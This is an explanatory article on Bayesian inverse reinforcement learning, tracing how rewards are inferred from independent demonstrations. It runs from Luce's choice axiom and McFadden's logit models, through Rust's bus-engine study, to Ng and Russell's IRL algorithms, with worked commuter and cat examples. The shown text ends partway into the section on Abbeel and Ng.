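# Inferring a Person's Reward from Independent Demonstrations: The Development of Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning

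## The basic idea: several demonstrations, one unknown reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. An observer watches a teacher, who may be a person or a computer program, carry out a task. (Papers also call the teacher the expert, the demonstrator or the agent.) The observer then looks for a reward function under which the teacher's behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect a high total reward. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state of affairs or to each action in it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and learns by trial and error to collect a high total reward.

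Researchers study the inverse problem largely because reward functions are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging into a congested freeway. A designer can award a point for matching the speed of the traffic, but must also add terms for the gaps in front and behind, then balance them all by trial and error. Recordings of human drivers already reflect how those drivers balanced these goals. A reward function also carries over to new surroundings better than a copy of the behaviour does, since a change in the road may make the old manoeuvres useless while the driver still wants the same things. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application. Researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters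 to 110 million Google Maps trips to find out what travellers want from a route, and the model improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

A person's behaviour is rarely enough to determine their reward. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Bayesian IRL therefore gives each candidate reward function a probability instead of choosing one. To combine several demonstrations, it multiplies their probabilities under each candidate reward, which is correct only if the demonstrations are independent given the reward.

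### The task and the values in it

Suppose a woman walks to work through a town. Her current corner is the state, s, and turning left, turning right and going straight on are the actions, a. Where she ends up may depend partly on chance (a drawbridge may be open), so the model includes transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

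A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function R(s,a) gives the worth of an action at the moment of taking it. The immediate reward is a poor guide to what a sensible person will do, though, because a pleasant street may lead to a dead end. IRL therefore works with the optimal Q-value, the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

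Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) · max_b Q*(s′,b)

The first term is the action's immediate reward. The second is the best she can do from the place where she ends up, averaged over the places the action might take her. Q* appears on both sides of the equation. When γ is below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies it, and a computer can find them by starting from any guess and repeatedly substituting the latest values into the right-hand side.

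### From values to choices

If the observer assumed that the teacher always takes the best action, a single wrong turn would be enough to rule out the true reward for good. Most work in Bayesian IRL assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, under which better actions are more probable and worse ones remain possible:

P(a|s,R) = exp(β · Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q*(s,b))

The number β is the rationality coefficient, which other papers write as α, c or 1/λ. When β is 0 the teacher picks at random, and as β grows the teacher comes to pick the best action almost every time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this smooth transition as one of the rule's attractions. The rule is much older than IRL and comes from the study of human choice.

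How often the teacher picks one action over another depends only on the difference in their values. If one action is worth 1 more than another and β = 1, the teacher picks it e (about 2.718) times as often. If it is worth 3 more, the teacher picks it about 20 times as often. So the rule makes small mistakes common and large ones rare, which seems right for a lot of human behaviour, though it might be wrong about any particular person.

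### Multiplying the demonstrations

The observer starts with a prior, P(R), the probability of each candidate reward function before any data. The likelihood, P(D|R), is the probability that a teacher with reward R would produce the observed set of demonstrations D. Bayes' theorem turns these into the posterior, the probability of each reward function after the data:

P(R|D) = P(D|R) · P(R) / P(D)

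The denominator is the same for every R and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The likelihood contains all the information about the teacher.

A demonstration, d, is one observed piece of behaviour. It may be a single action in a single state, or a whole trajectory, such as one walk from home to office. With n of them, the standard assumption is

P(D|R) = P(d₁|R) · P(d₂|R) · … · P(dₙ|R)

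This is conditional independence given the reward. Someone who already knew R and the states in which the teacher acted would learn nothing more about one demonstration from seeing another. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) explicitly make this assumption. They take the teacher's actions to be independent given the optimal Q-values and multiply one Boltzmann probability per observed action.

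The assumption greatly reduces the number of probabilities the observer needs. If a person chooses between two routes on a hundred mornings, the observer needs only the probability of each morning's choice under each candidate reward. Without the assumption, the observer would need a probability for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of choices under each candidate reward.

### Five mornings on the street

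In this invented example, a commuter chooses each morning between a street, which is quicker, and a path through a park. An observer considers two hypotheses about her reward. Under "time", the street is worth 1 more to the commuter than the park path, and under "greenery", the park path is worth 1 more. The observer thinks them equally likely beforehand and sets β = 1. Today's route doesn't affect tomorrow's options, so these differences in reward are also differences in Q*.

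If "time" is true, she takes the street with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.731. If "greenery" is true, she takes it with probability 1/(e + 1), or about 0.269. The first probability is e times the second, so each morning she takes the street multiplies the odds in favour of "time" by e, or about 2.718, and each morning she takes the park divides them by the same amount.

| Street mornings in a row | Odds for "time" | Log-odds | Probability of "time" |
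|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 148.4 | 5 | 99.3% |

The probabilities rise by less and less as they approach 100 percent, but the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rise by the same amount with each street morning, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. For a mixed record, the log-odds are the number of street mornings minus the number of park mornings, regardless of order. Four street mornings and one park morning give 3, the same as three street mornings alone.

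A commuter who really fits "time" with β = 1 takes the street on only 73.1 percent of mornings. The log-odds therefore rise by an average of 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 per morning, and the observer needs about ten mornings, not five, to reach 99 percent. In the long run, the log-odds still grow in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Errors in the model add up in the same way. If the observer's figure for a single morning is slightly too favourable to "time", the same error is added every morning, and more data makes the observer more confident in the skewed result.

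The choice of β determines how quickly the odds change, even when the commuter's behavior is the same. Each morning the commuter takes the street adds β to the log-odds. With β = 2, five such mornings would give odds of about 22,000 to one, while with β near zero, a year of them would barely change the odds.

### Independent, and still correlated

The demonstrations are independent given the reward, but they are correlated for an observer who does not know it. The observer can learn about the reward from each demonstration, and so about what the teacher will do next.

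Before the first morning, the observer gives the street a probability of 50 percent. After one street morning, "time" has a probability of 0.731, so the probability of the street on the second morning is 0.731 × 0.731 + 0.269 × 0.269, or 60.7 percent. After five street mornings, the probability of the street on the next morning is 72.8 percent. It can never pass 73.1 percent, which is the probability an observer certain of "time" would give the street.

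The size of this correlation also indicates how much the observer can learn. Before seeing any mornings, the observer gives two street mornings in a row a probability of 0.303, compared with 0.25 if the mornings were independent. The difference of 0.053 equals the variance of the street's probability across the two hypotheses. It would be zero only if "time" and "greenery" gave the street the same probability. The mornings would then be independent for the observer too, who could learn nothing about the reward from any number of them.

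### Actions, trajectories and people

Researchers make the independence assumption at different levels, and a set of data can satisfy it at one level and break it at another.

Within a single trajectory, the independence assumption applies to the actions. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, write the probability of a trajectory as the product of its action probabilities, provided that the policy is stationary (it does not change with time or with what happened earlier) and Markovian (it depends only on the present state). The states are not independent, since a walker at one corner was at a neighbouring corner a minute ago, but the product includes only the probability of each action given the state in which it was taken. Bajgar and colleagues explain that the transition probabilities, which are also part of the full probability of a trajectory, can be left out because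 they do not depend on the teacher's reward and so cancel when the observer compares one reward function with another. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that under this assumption, once the reward and the present state are known, a person's earlier actions do not help to predict the next one.

Methods that learn from several demonstrations by one teacher can assume that the trajectories are related only through the reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) makes this assumption for a teacher observed in a series of different mazes. It treats the trajectories as conditionally independent given the reward function and the layout of each maze, so the likelihood is a product over trajectories and over the actions in each. In the experiment, the learner picks each new maze based on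 what the teacher did in the earlier ones. The likelihood still has this product form because the choice of maze depends only on what the learner has already seen, and each factor is conditioned on the maze.

Actions within a demonstration can depend on each other even when the demonstrations are independent, and the reverse is also possible. A driver who is in a hurry one morning will drive fast at every junction of that trip, so the actions within the trip share a cause, but trips on different days may still be independent. A driver who has a bad experience in a tunnel and avoids it from then on may choose each turn based only on the current junction, but the later trips still depend on the earlier one.

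Treating teachers as independent assumes that one person's behaviour does not affect another's and that no outside influence affects both. Rawat and Rust give the form that economists use, a product with one factor for each person in each period. Their formula also has a single set of unknown parameters for the whole sample, which is a separate choice from independence. If each commuter has her own reward and the observer treats those rewards as unrelated, multiplying the factors is still correct, but the problem splits into a separate one for each person, and the behaviour of a thousand other commuters gives no information about this one's reward. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) assumes that demonstrations are independent across groups but allows members of the same group to respond to each other.

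Papers on Bayesian IRL sometimes use "independent" in a different sense. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir suggest that an observer with no other information use a prior in which the rewards of different states are independent. This is an assumption about the reward function, made before seeing any data, and it doesn't affect whether the demonstrations are independent once the reward is fixed.

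### What the commuter calculation took for granted

The figure of 99.3 percent depends on a number of assumptions about the commuter, none of which the five mornings themselves could establish.

The calculation assumes that she has one fixed reward. If she instead hurries on days with an early meeting and otherwise prefers trees, a week with three street mornings and two park mornings still gives log-odds of 1, or a probability of 73.1 percent, for "time", even though neither hypothesis describes her.

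The basic setup assumes that the commuter knows her options and what they lead to, and that the observer knows them too. Arora and Doshi describe the classical problem as having fully known transition probabilities and perfectly observed trajectories. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption that people's beliefs about what will happen match the real probabilities. A commuter who wrongly believes that the park gates are locked will take the street every day, however much she likes trees. Rawat and Rust also mention research that infers beliefs from behaviour when the reward is known. For professional tennis servers the reward is fairly obvious (winning the game), so one can estimate what they believe about their chances from where they aim their serves. Behaviour depends on both wants and beliefs, so an observer has to hold one fixed to infer the other.

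She is not learning. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, note that standard methods assume the teacher's policy is constant, while people in a new environment change what they do as they learn about it. Ramachandran and Amir also exclude deliberate learning by assuming that the teacher does not try out actions just to see what happens. A newcomer to the town might walk down the street on Monday just to see what is there.

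The model assumes that the commuter has no habit and decides afresh each morning. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that people tend to repeat the same action in the same state, whether from a lasting bias, from muscle memory or because thinking takes effort. If the commuter chose once and then stopped thinking about it, five mornings may provide little more evidence than one. Under "time" with β = 1, the probability that she takes the street on all five mornings is only about 21 percent, and the probability that she takes it on twenty out of twenty is about 0.2 percent. Someone who takes the street every working day for a month is much too regular for the model under either hypothesis, which suggests that β should be higher or that something other than the reward connects the mornings.

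Ho and colleagues observe that IRL typically treats the teacher as simply doing the task, not as showing someone how to do it. Under this assumption, a cook does not know or does not care that anyone is watching. But a cook who is teaching an observer may exaggerate her movements when she washes her hands after touching raw chicken, to show that this step matters. She would have no reason to exaggerate them if she were alone.

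Last, her errors are random in the way the Boltzmann rule describes. She makes them more often when they lose her less reward, and her errors on one morning are unrelated to those on the next. In the economists' version of the model, what looks like an error is her response to a passing influence that she knows about and the observer does not, such as rain or a sore foot. The model treats these influences as independent over time, although a sore foot usually lasts more than a day. Rawat and Rust describe this independence as a restrictive assumption that researchers make to simplify computation.

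A wrong β makes each factor in the product wrong, but the mornings could still be independent given the reward. If the commuter acts from habit or has a fresh memory of yesterday's walk, the mornings are no longer independent given the reward, and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. The effect of the commuter's mistake about the locked gates depends on whether the observer knows about it. An observer who knows can include the mistake in the probability of each morning and keep multiplying. If the observer doesn't know, the mistake is a second hidden cause that the mornings share, and an observer who multiplies anyway attributes the effects of both causes to the reward.

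## 1959 to 1998: choice models and the econometrics of repeated decisions

Psychologists developed the exponential choice rule to describe how people choose between objects such as tones or drinks. Economists then used it to estimate people's preferences from records of their choices, multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices as if they were independent. They encountered problems with this independence assumption long before Ramachandran and Amir adopted it for Bayesian IRL in 2007.

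### Luce's axiom

Suppose a guest picks tea twice as often as coffee when the host offers only those two. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom under which the guest must still be twice as likely to pick tea as coffee when the host adds milk or any other option. As Rodríguez explains, the odds between two options do not depend on the rest of the choice set. This property is called independence from irrelevant alternatives.

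The axiom leads directly to a formula. Give coffee a weight of 1 and give every other drink a weight equal to its odds against coffee, so that tea gets 2 and milk, if the guest picks it half as often as coffee, gets 0.5. These odds are the same for every menu, so the same weights work for every menu. The probability of picking option i from a set S is then its share of the total weight:

P(i|S) = v_i / Σ_j∈S v_j

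With all three drinks on offer, the guest picks tea with probability 2/3.5, or 57 percent. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) restates Luce's result that the axiom holds exactly when such positive weights exist, and that these weights are unique up to multiplication by a constant.

Any positive weight v can be written as e^u for some number u, which turns Luce's formula into the exponential rule. But the axiom does not specify what determines u. Setting u equal to β times the optimal Q-value is a further assumption, and it is what lets an observer learn about rewards from choices.

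### The same rule from random noise

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a different theory, in which each option has a fixed value u_i plus a random amount X_i, and the person picks the option with the largest total. Thurstone assumed that the random amounts were normally distributed. For choices between two options, his predictions are almost identical to Luce's.

Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found that the two theories agree exactly, for choice sets of any size, when the noise has the double exponential (or extreme-value) distribution, in which the probability that X is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Yellott proves this in a few steps by writing X_i as −log Y_i, where Y_i is an exponentially distributed waiting time with a mean of 1. With v_i = e^(u_i), the total u_i + X_i becomes log(v_i/Y_i), so the option with the largest total is the one with the smallest Y_i/v_i. Suppose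 each option has an alarm clock that rings at time Y_i/v_i. Until it rings, each clock has a constant rate v_i of ringing, and the person picks the option whose clock rings first. The probability that a particular clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's formula.

Yellott's proof assumes that the noise is independent across options. Under that assumption, the double exponential is the only noise distribution that reproduces Luce's rule when people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs. For pairs alone, other distributions also reproduce it.

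### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known counterexample to Luce's axiom involves two options that are practically the same. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a University of Chicago handout, credits it to the economist Daniel McFadden. Suppose that half of a town's commuters take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus, and that nobody cares about the colour. Luce's weights are 2, 1 and 1. If the bus company withdraws the blue bus, its passengers will presumably take the red one, and the train will keep half the commuters. But under Luce's rule the odds between the train and the red bus must stay at 2 to 1, so the train's share rises to 67 percent.

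The mistake is to assume that the noise terms are independent. A commuter who dislikes buses this morning, perhaps because the stop is crowded, dislikes both of them, so the noise terms of the two buses are correlated. Noise shared by all the options cancels when the person compares them, so the error comes from noise that only some options share. Yellott points out that copying every option equally is also harmless. A guest offered ten identical cups each of coffee, tea and milk should pick coffee as often as a guest offered one cup of each, and Luce's rule gives this result.

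This problem also affects an observer who infers rewards, because the observer decides what counts as a separate action. Suppose the observer of the commuter who chose between a street and a park lists the street's two pavements as separate actions of equal value. The probability of the street then rises from 73 to 84 percent under "time" and from 27 to 42 percent under "greenery". If the commuter takes the street on five mornings, the odds for "time" are now about 31 to 1 instead of 148 to 1, although the commuter has done nothing different.

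### From one choice to many

McFadden turned the rule into a method for estimating preferences. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) traces his approach to Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak, and says a problem about the choice of highway routes prompted it. He wrote a program to fit the model in 1965 and set out the method in a working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972). To find the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, the program maximises the logarithm of the product of the choices' probabilities.

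Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* lists two independence assumptions. Independence of the noise across alternatives gives the exponential rule, and independence across individuals lets the analyst multiply their probabilities. The red and blue buses violate the first assumption, but commuters may still choose independently of one another.

How the analyst collects the choices also matters. McFadden's formula assumes a random sample of the population, but a survey on board a bus reaches only people who took the bus. Treating such a survey as a random sample generally gives wrong estimates, however many passengers respond. Charles Manski and Steven Lerman worked out weights that correct for this.

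In 1964 Rudolf Kalman posed another inverse problem, this time in control engineering. He asked which costs would make a given control law optimal, where a control law is a fixed rule that turns a machine's state into a control input. He solved this for linear systems with one control input and quadratic costs. Kalman's controller makes no errors and the engineer knows its rule exactly, so the task is to find all the costs that fit the rule, and no likelihood is involved.

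### Harold Zurcher's buses

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, combined the inverse problem, the exponential rule and a long series of decisions by one person. Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, he could keep the engine and pay for its upkeep, or replace it with a new or rebuilt one. Operations researchers had long calculated the best replacement schedule from assumed costs. Rust described his task as the "inverse" problem of inferring the costs from the schedule.

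Zurcher gave Rust his records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted the model to the 104 newest, which provided 8,156 monthly observations and 60 engine replacements. The state, x, is the mileage since the last replacement. Keeping the engine has a reward of −c(x), where c is the monthly operating cost, including the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Replacing it has a reward of −RC − c(0), where RC is the cost of a replacement.

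If mileage were all that mattered, Zurcher would replace every engine at the same threshold, but he replaced one at 82,400 miles and another at 387,300. Rust accounted for this variation by adding an unobserved amount, ε, to the reward of each option. Zurcher knows both amounts when he decides, but the statistician doesn't. They might reflect a failed component, a driver's report that the bus runs smoothly, or the lack of a free service bay in the workshop. Rust chose this approach over adding random errors to the threshold rule. He thought such errors would make the model inconsistent, since it would describe a man who optimises and also departs from his own optimum at random.

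### How the likelihood splits into factors

Rust's conditional independence assumption restricts how mileage and the unobserved amounts develop from one month to the next:

p(x′,ε′|x,ε,i) = q(ε′|x′) · p(x′|x,i)

Here i is the decision to keep or replace, and the primes mark next month's values. The first factor assumes that, given next month's mileage, next month's ε does not depend on this month's. The second assumes that ε does not affect how far the bus travels. A noisy gearbox that Zurcher notices in March and leaves until April would violate the first assumption, because it would affect ε in both months.

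With extreme-value noise that is also independent between the two options, the probability of a decision is

P(i|x) = exp(r(x,i) + γ · EV(x,i)) / Σ_j exp(r(x,j) + γ · EV(x,j))

where r is the part of the reward that depends on mileage and EV is the expected value of all that follows. This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, except that where Q* has a maximum over the later actions, Rust has the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

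EV(x,i) = Σ_x′ p(x′|x,i) · log Σ_j exp(r(x′,j) + γ · EV(x′,j))

If keeping and replacing are each worth 10 next month, their maximum is 10, but Rust's formula gives 10.69. The formula adds 0.69 because Zurcher will see next month's ε before he decides and can pick whichever option it favours. A Boltzmann teacher who plans with Q* uses the maximum, 10.

Shum, in *Lecture notes*, derives the likelihood for one bus in steps. The probability of the whole record is the product of each month's probability given all earlier months. Because mileage is Markov and the decision rule depends only on the current state, the previous month is enough. Conditional independence then separates the decision from the mileage:

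P(data|θ) = Π_t P(i_t|x_t,θ) · p(x_t|x_t−1,i_t−1,θ)

The symbol θ stands for all the unknown parameters. An earlier decision can still affect a later one, but only through the mileage, which a new engine resets to zero. Rust multiplied the likelihoods of the individual buses to get the likelihood for the whole fleet. A referee objected that one man was scheduling all the buses, so a shortage of service bays could delay several replacements at once. Rust agreed but thought the effect minor compared with possible failures of conditional independence over time.

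### The nested fixed point algorithm and the estimates

Each candidate set of costs implies different future values, so Rust had to solve Zurcher's planning problem again for every candidate. His nested fixed point algorithm has an inner loop that solves for EV and an outer loop that changes the parameters to raise the likelihood. He divided mileage into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. On an IBM PC, one evaluation of the likelihood and its derivatives on the full data took about four minutes, including one minute for the inner loop. The mileage probabilities have their own factors in the likelihood, so he could estimate them first without solving the planning problem.

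Rust could estimate costs from choices only relative to the size of the noise, which he fixed arbitrarily. He then used the company's actual replacement costs to convert the estimates into dollars. For the newer buses, the estimated replacement cost was 11.73 units and the actual cost was $9,499, so a unit was worth about $810. On these figures, monthly upkeep rose by about $3.91 for every 5,000 miles (Rust printed $3.75), compared with $1.70 for the 1975 buses. This difference explains why Zurcher replaced the newer engines about 57,600 miles earlier, even though they cost about 25 percent more to replace.

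Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead. A model with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 fitted the pooled data significantly better than one with a discount factor of 0, in which only the current month counts. But discount factors of 0.9999 and 0.98 fitted almost equally well. Rust then showed Zurcher several curves of replacement probability against mileage, and Zurcher picked the ones from Rust's preferred models, which level off at 7 or 8 percent a month.

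Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found an error in how the original program coded the mileage. The program rounded up where it should have rounded down, which put 60 monthly mileage changes in the wrong category, all in months with a replacement. Correcting the error changed the statistic for the test of foresight only from 12.78 to 12.94, so Rust's conclusion stands. Ferrall's cost estimates for the 90-interval model match Rust's almost to the last digit, but he also reports that the search for the forward-looking estimates stopped before it had clearly converged, which makes the match weaker confirmation.

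### When the months are not independent

Rust tested conditional independence by adding the previous month's decision to the choice model. If mileage captures everything from earlier months that affects the current decision, the previous decision should have no additional predictive value. He found no strong evidence against the assumption for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15), but rejected it for the newer buses (p = 0.004) and the pooled sample (p = 0.000004). He suspected that the cause was lasting differences between buses that the model treated as identical.

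Such differences can distort the inferred costs. Suppose half the engines in a fleet are sturdy and the manager replaces 2 percent of them each month, while the other half are fragile and he replaces 10 percent. The overall replacement rate starts at 6 percent. After two years, 89 percent of the surviving original engines are sturdy and the rate has fallen to 2.9 percent. No engine has become cheaper to keep, but an observer who thinks all the engines are alike will conclude that old engines cost less to keep than new ones.

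Economists also want to know whether an earlier choice changes a later one or whether both reflect a lasting taste. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2017), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, trace this distinction to the economist James Heckman. Imagine a town where half of the commuters take the street on 90 percent of mornings and the rest take it on 10 percent, each choosing afresh every day. In a second town, all the commuters are alike and repeat yesterday's route 82 percent of the time out of habit. In both towns, half of all trips use the street and 82 percent of commuters repeat their route from one day to the next, so we can't distinguish the towns by observing each person for two mornings. We can with a third morning, because after two street mornings the chance of another is 89 percent in the first town and still 82 percent in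 the second. If roadworks closed the street for a day, habits would shift in the second town, while commuters in the first would go back to their old routes.

One remedy is to assume that people come in a few types and estimate how common each type is. Economists call this a random-effects model, and its estimates are only as good as the assumed types. Fixed-effects methods allow each person a separate lasting taste and assume nothing about how tastes are distributed. Estimating every taste directly usually fails when each person's record is short, because errors in the estimated tastes carry over into the parameters everyone shares, and adding more people does not remove those errors.

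The statistician Erling Andersen and the economist Gary Chamberlain found a way to cancel out the tastes. Suppose a commuter's personal liking for the street is a, and rain adds b to its value. The analyst observes commuters on one rainy and one dry morning, and compares those who took the street only in the rain with those who took it only in the dry. The first pattern has a probability proportional to e^(a+b) and the second to e^a, with the same denominator, so their ratio is e^b for any a. If b is 1, 73 percent of the commuters who switched will have taken the street in the rain. Commuters who took the same route on both mornings don't affect the estimate. The analyst learns the effect of rain but nothing about a, which is a serious limitation for IRL because a is part of what the observer wants to find out.

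A lasting taste is harder to cancel out when people plan ahead, because it then affects the value of every future state as well as today's reward. Aguirregabiria and colleagues found pairs of histories for which it still cancels, provided that the taste and the changing state contribute separately to the immediate reward and that the state follows a fixed rule, such as counting the months since the last replacement. Their results do not cover Rust's mileage, which grows by a random amount. They also still assume that the temporary influences are independent over time, so their method can handle an engine that is always fragile but not a gearbox that is noisy for three months. An analyst who allows for such a gearbox can no longer treat each month's decision as a separate factor and has to average over every possible history of the hidden influence. The same problem returned when machine-learning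 researchers began to model hidden causes in demonstrations.

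## 1998 to 2006: inverse reinforcement learning before the Bayesian version

In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell presented the problem of inferring rewards to machine-learning researchers and called it inverse reinforcement learning. In his version, an observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of its physical surroundings, and must work out the reward function that the agent is optimising. Rust had done this for one maintenance manager and a few unknown costs, but Russell wanted a method for agents in general.

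According to Arora and Doshi, Russell was interested in IRL partly because he thought it could provide computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand. For example, a foraging bee may weigh nectar against flying distance, time and the danger from predators, and a biologist can work out those weights only by watching bees. Russell's other reason was apprenticeship learning, in which a program infers a skilled teacher's reward and then uses it to choose its own policy.

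### When is a policy optimal?

Two years later, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms. Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which the observer knows the teacher's whole policy and the policy is optimal. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state, so R is a list with one number per state.

Call the action that the teacher takes in each state a₁, even if it is a different movement in different states. Let P_a1 be the table of transition probabilities when the teacher takes a₁, with one row for each present state and one column for each next state, and let P_a be the same table for some other action a. Let V list the value of each state, meaning the expected discounted reward of a teacher who starts there and keeps to her policy. That value is the present reward plus the discounted value of wherever she goes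 next:

V = R + γ P_a1 V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R

Here I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the inverse adds up the present reward and all later ones for each state, as multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) does for a single number.

The teacher collects R(s) whatever she does in state s, so her action is at least as good as another exactly when it leads, on average, to states that are at least as valuable. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes this step as P_a1 V ≥ P_a V. Putting in the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

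(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

This is one inequality for each state and alternative action. Each compares following the policy with taking the alternative action once and then returning to the policy. Checking these single departures is enough to show that the policy is optimal, because if none of them helps in any state, the policy's values satisfy the equation for Q*, which has only one solution.

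Imagine a cat in a flat with three rooms in a row: bedroom, hall and kitchen. At each step it can move one room towards the kitchen or one room towards the bedroom, and at either end of the flat it can also stay where it is. The cat always heads for the kitchen and stays there. If B, H and K are the rewards for a step spent in each room, and γ is 0.9, the values are

V(kitchen) = K + 0.9K + 0.81K + … = 10K

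V(hall) = H + 9K

V(bedroom) = B + 0.9H + 8.1K

In the kitchen, the cat stays when it could have gone to the hall, so V(kitchen) ≥ V(hall), which simplifies to K ≥ H. In the bedroom, it goes to the hall when it could have stayed, so V(hall) ≥ V(bedroom), which simplifies to B ≤ 0.9K + 0.1H. In the hall, it prefers the kitchen to the bedroom, which gives 1.9K ≥ 0.9H + B, but this follows from the other two conditions.

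A reward of 1 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere meets these conditions. So does a reward of 1 for the kitchen, 0.85 for the bedroom and 0 for the hall, which would describe a cat that likes the bedroom nearly as much as the kitchen. A reward of 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the bedroom and −2 for the hall would describe a cat that hates the hall and hurries through it, but all three cats would behave the same way.

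### The zero reward

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. When R is zero, the left side of the condition is a table of numbers multiplied by a list of zeros, so it equals zero and the condition holds for every policy in every MDP. Any reward that is constant across states also fits any behaviour, because the cat would collect the same total wherever it went.

Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. A stricter condition, with > in place of ≥, gets rid of the zero reward and the constant ones, but it keeps all three of the cats above. Watching the cat for another year wouldn't help either, because the observer already knows what it does in every room. (Later work established which rewards such data can tell apart.)

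### Linear programs that pick one answer

Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes two of them. The first is a margin: the teacher's action should beat the next best action by as much as possible. Since doubling all the rewards would double the margin, the rewards also need an upper limit on their size. The second is a penalty on the sum of the absolute rewards, multiplied by a coefficient λ, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. The observer then maximises

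Σ_s (margin in state s) − λ · Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and the limit. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently even with thousands of unknowns.

For the cat, the three margins add up to 3.8K − 1.8H − 2B. With rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, the answer depends on λ:

| Penalty λ | Kitchen | Hall | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
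| 1.8 to 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 to 3.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a small penalty λ, the inferred reward is that of a cat that hates two of its three rooms. With a larger penalty, it is that of a cat that only cares about the kitchen, and a very large penalty gives the zero reward again. The cat's behaviour is the same in every row. No λ gives the reward of a cat that is fond of the bedroom, although that reward fits the behaviour perfectly. Ng and Russell present the criteria as natural heuristics and do not claim that these criteria find the true reward. Ramachandran and Amir later proved that the resulting answer is a special case of Bayesian IRL.

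When there are too many states to list, the program treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb, and looks for the weights. It can't include a condition for every state, so it uses a sample of states. There may also be no weights other than zero that make the teacher's policy optimal, because the features leave out something that matters to her. In that case, the program penalises violations of the conditions instead of forbidding them, as slides from Brown University (2024) explain.

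In practice, the observer rarely knows the whole policy and has only some recorded trajectories. For this case, Ng and Russell proposed a third algorithm, which needs a simulator of the task. It estimates the value of the teacher's policy by averaging the discounted features over the recorded trajectories, and does the same for a randomly chosen policy in the simulator. A linear program finds the weights under which the teacher's policy outperforms the random one by the largest amount. The algorithm then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies being compared with the teacher's, and solves the program again, repeating these steps with each new policy.

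The experiments were small and included a 25-square grid with a reward in one corner, a grid with continuous positions, and the "mountain car", a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. In the 25-square grid, raising λ produced simpler rewards, and with a suitable λ the inferred reward was close to the true one. In the continuous grid, the policy computed from the inferred reward eventually did about as well as the optimal policy, but the two chose different actions in a small share of positions. The teachers were computed policies, optimal or nearly so, which makes these results weak evidence about learning from people. The Brown slides call the trajectory algorithm an important first step but not very practical or efficient.

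### Matching the teacher without finding the reward

A learner may be able to perform a task well without knowing the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this idea to develop a method with guarantees in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the teacher's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. In driving, one feature might be 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise.

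The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t) | π]

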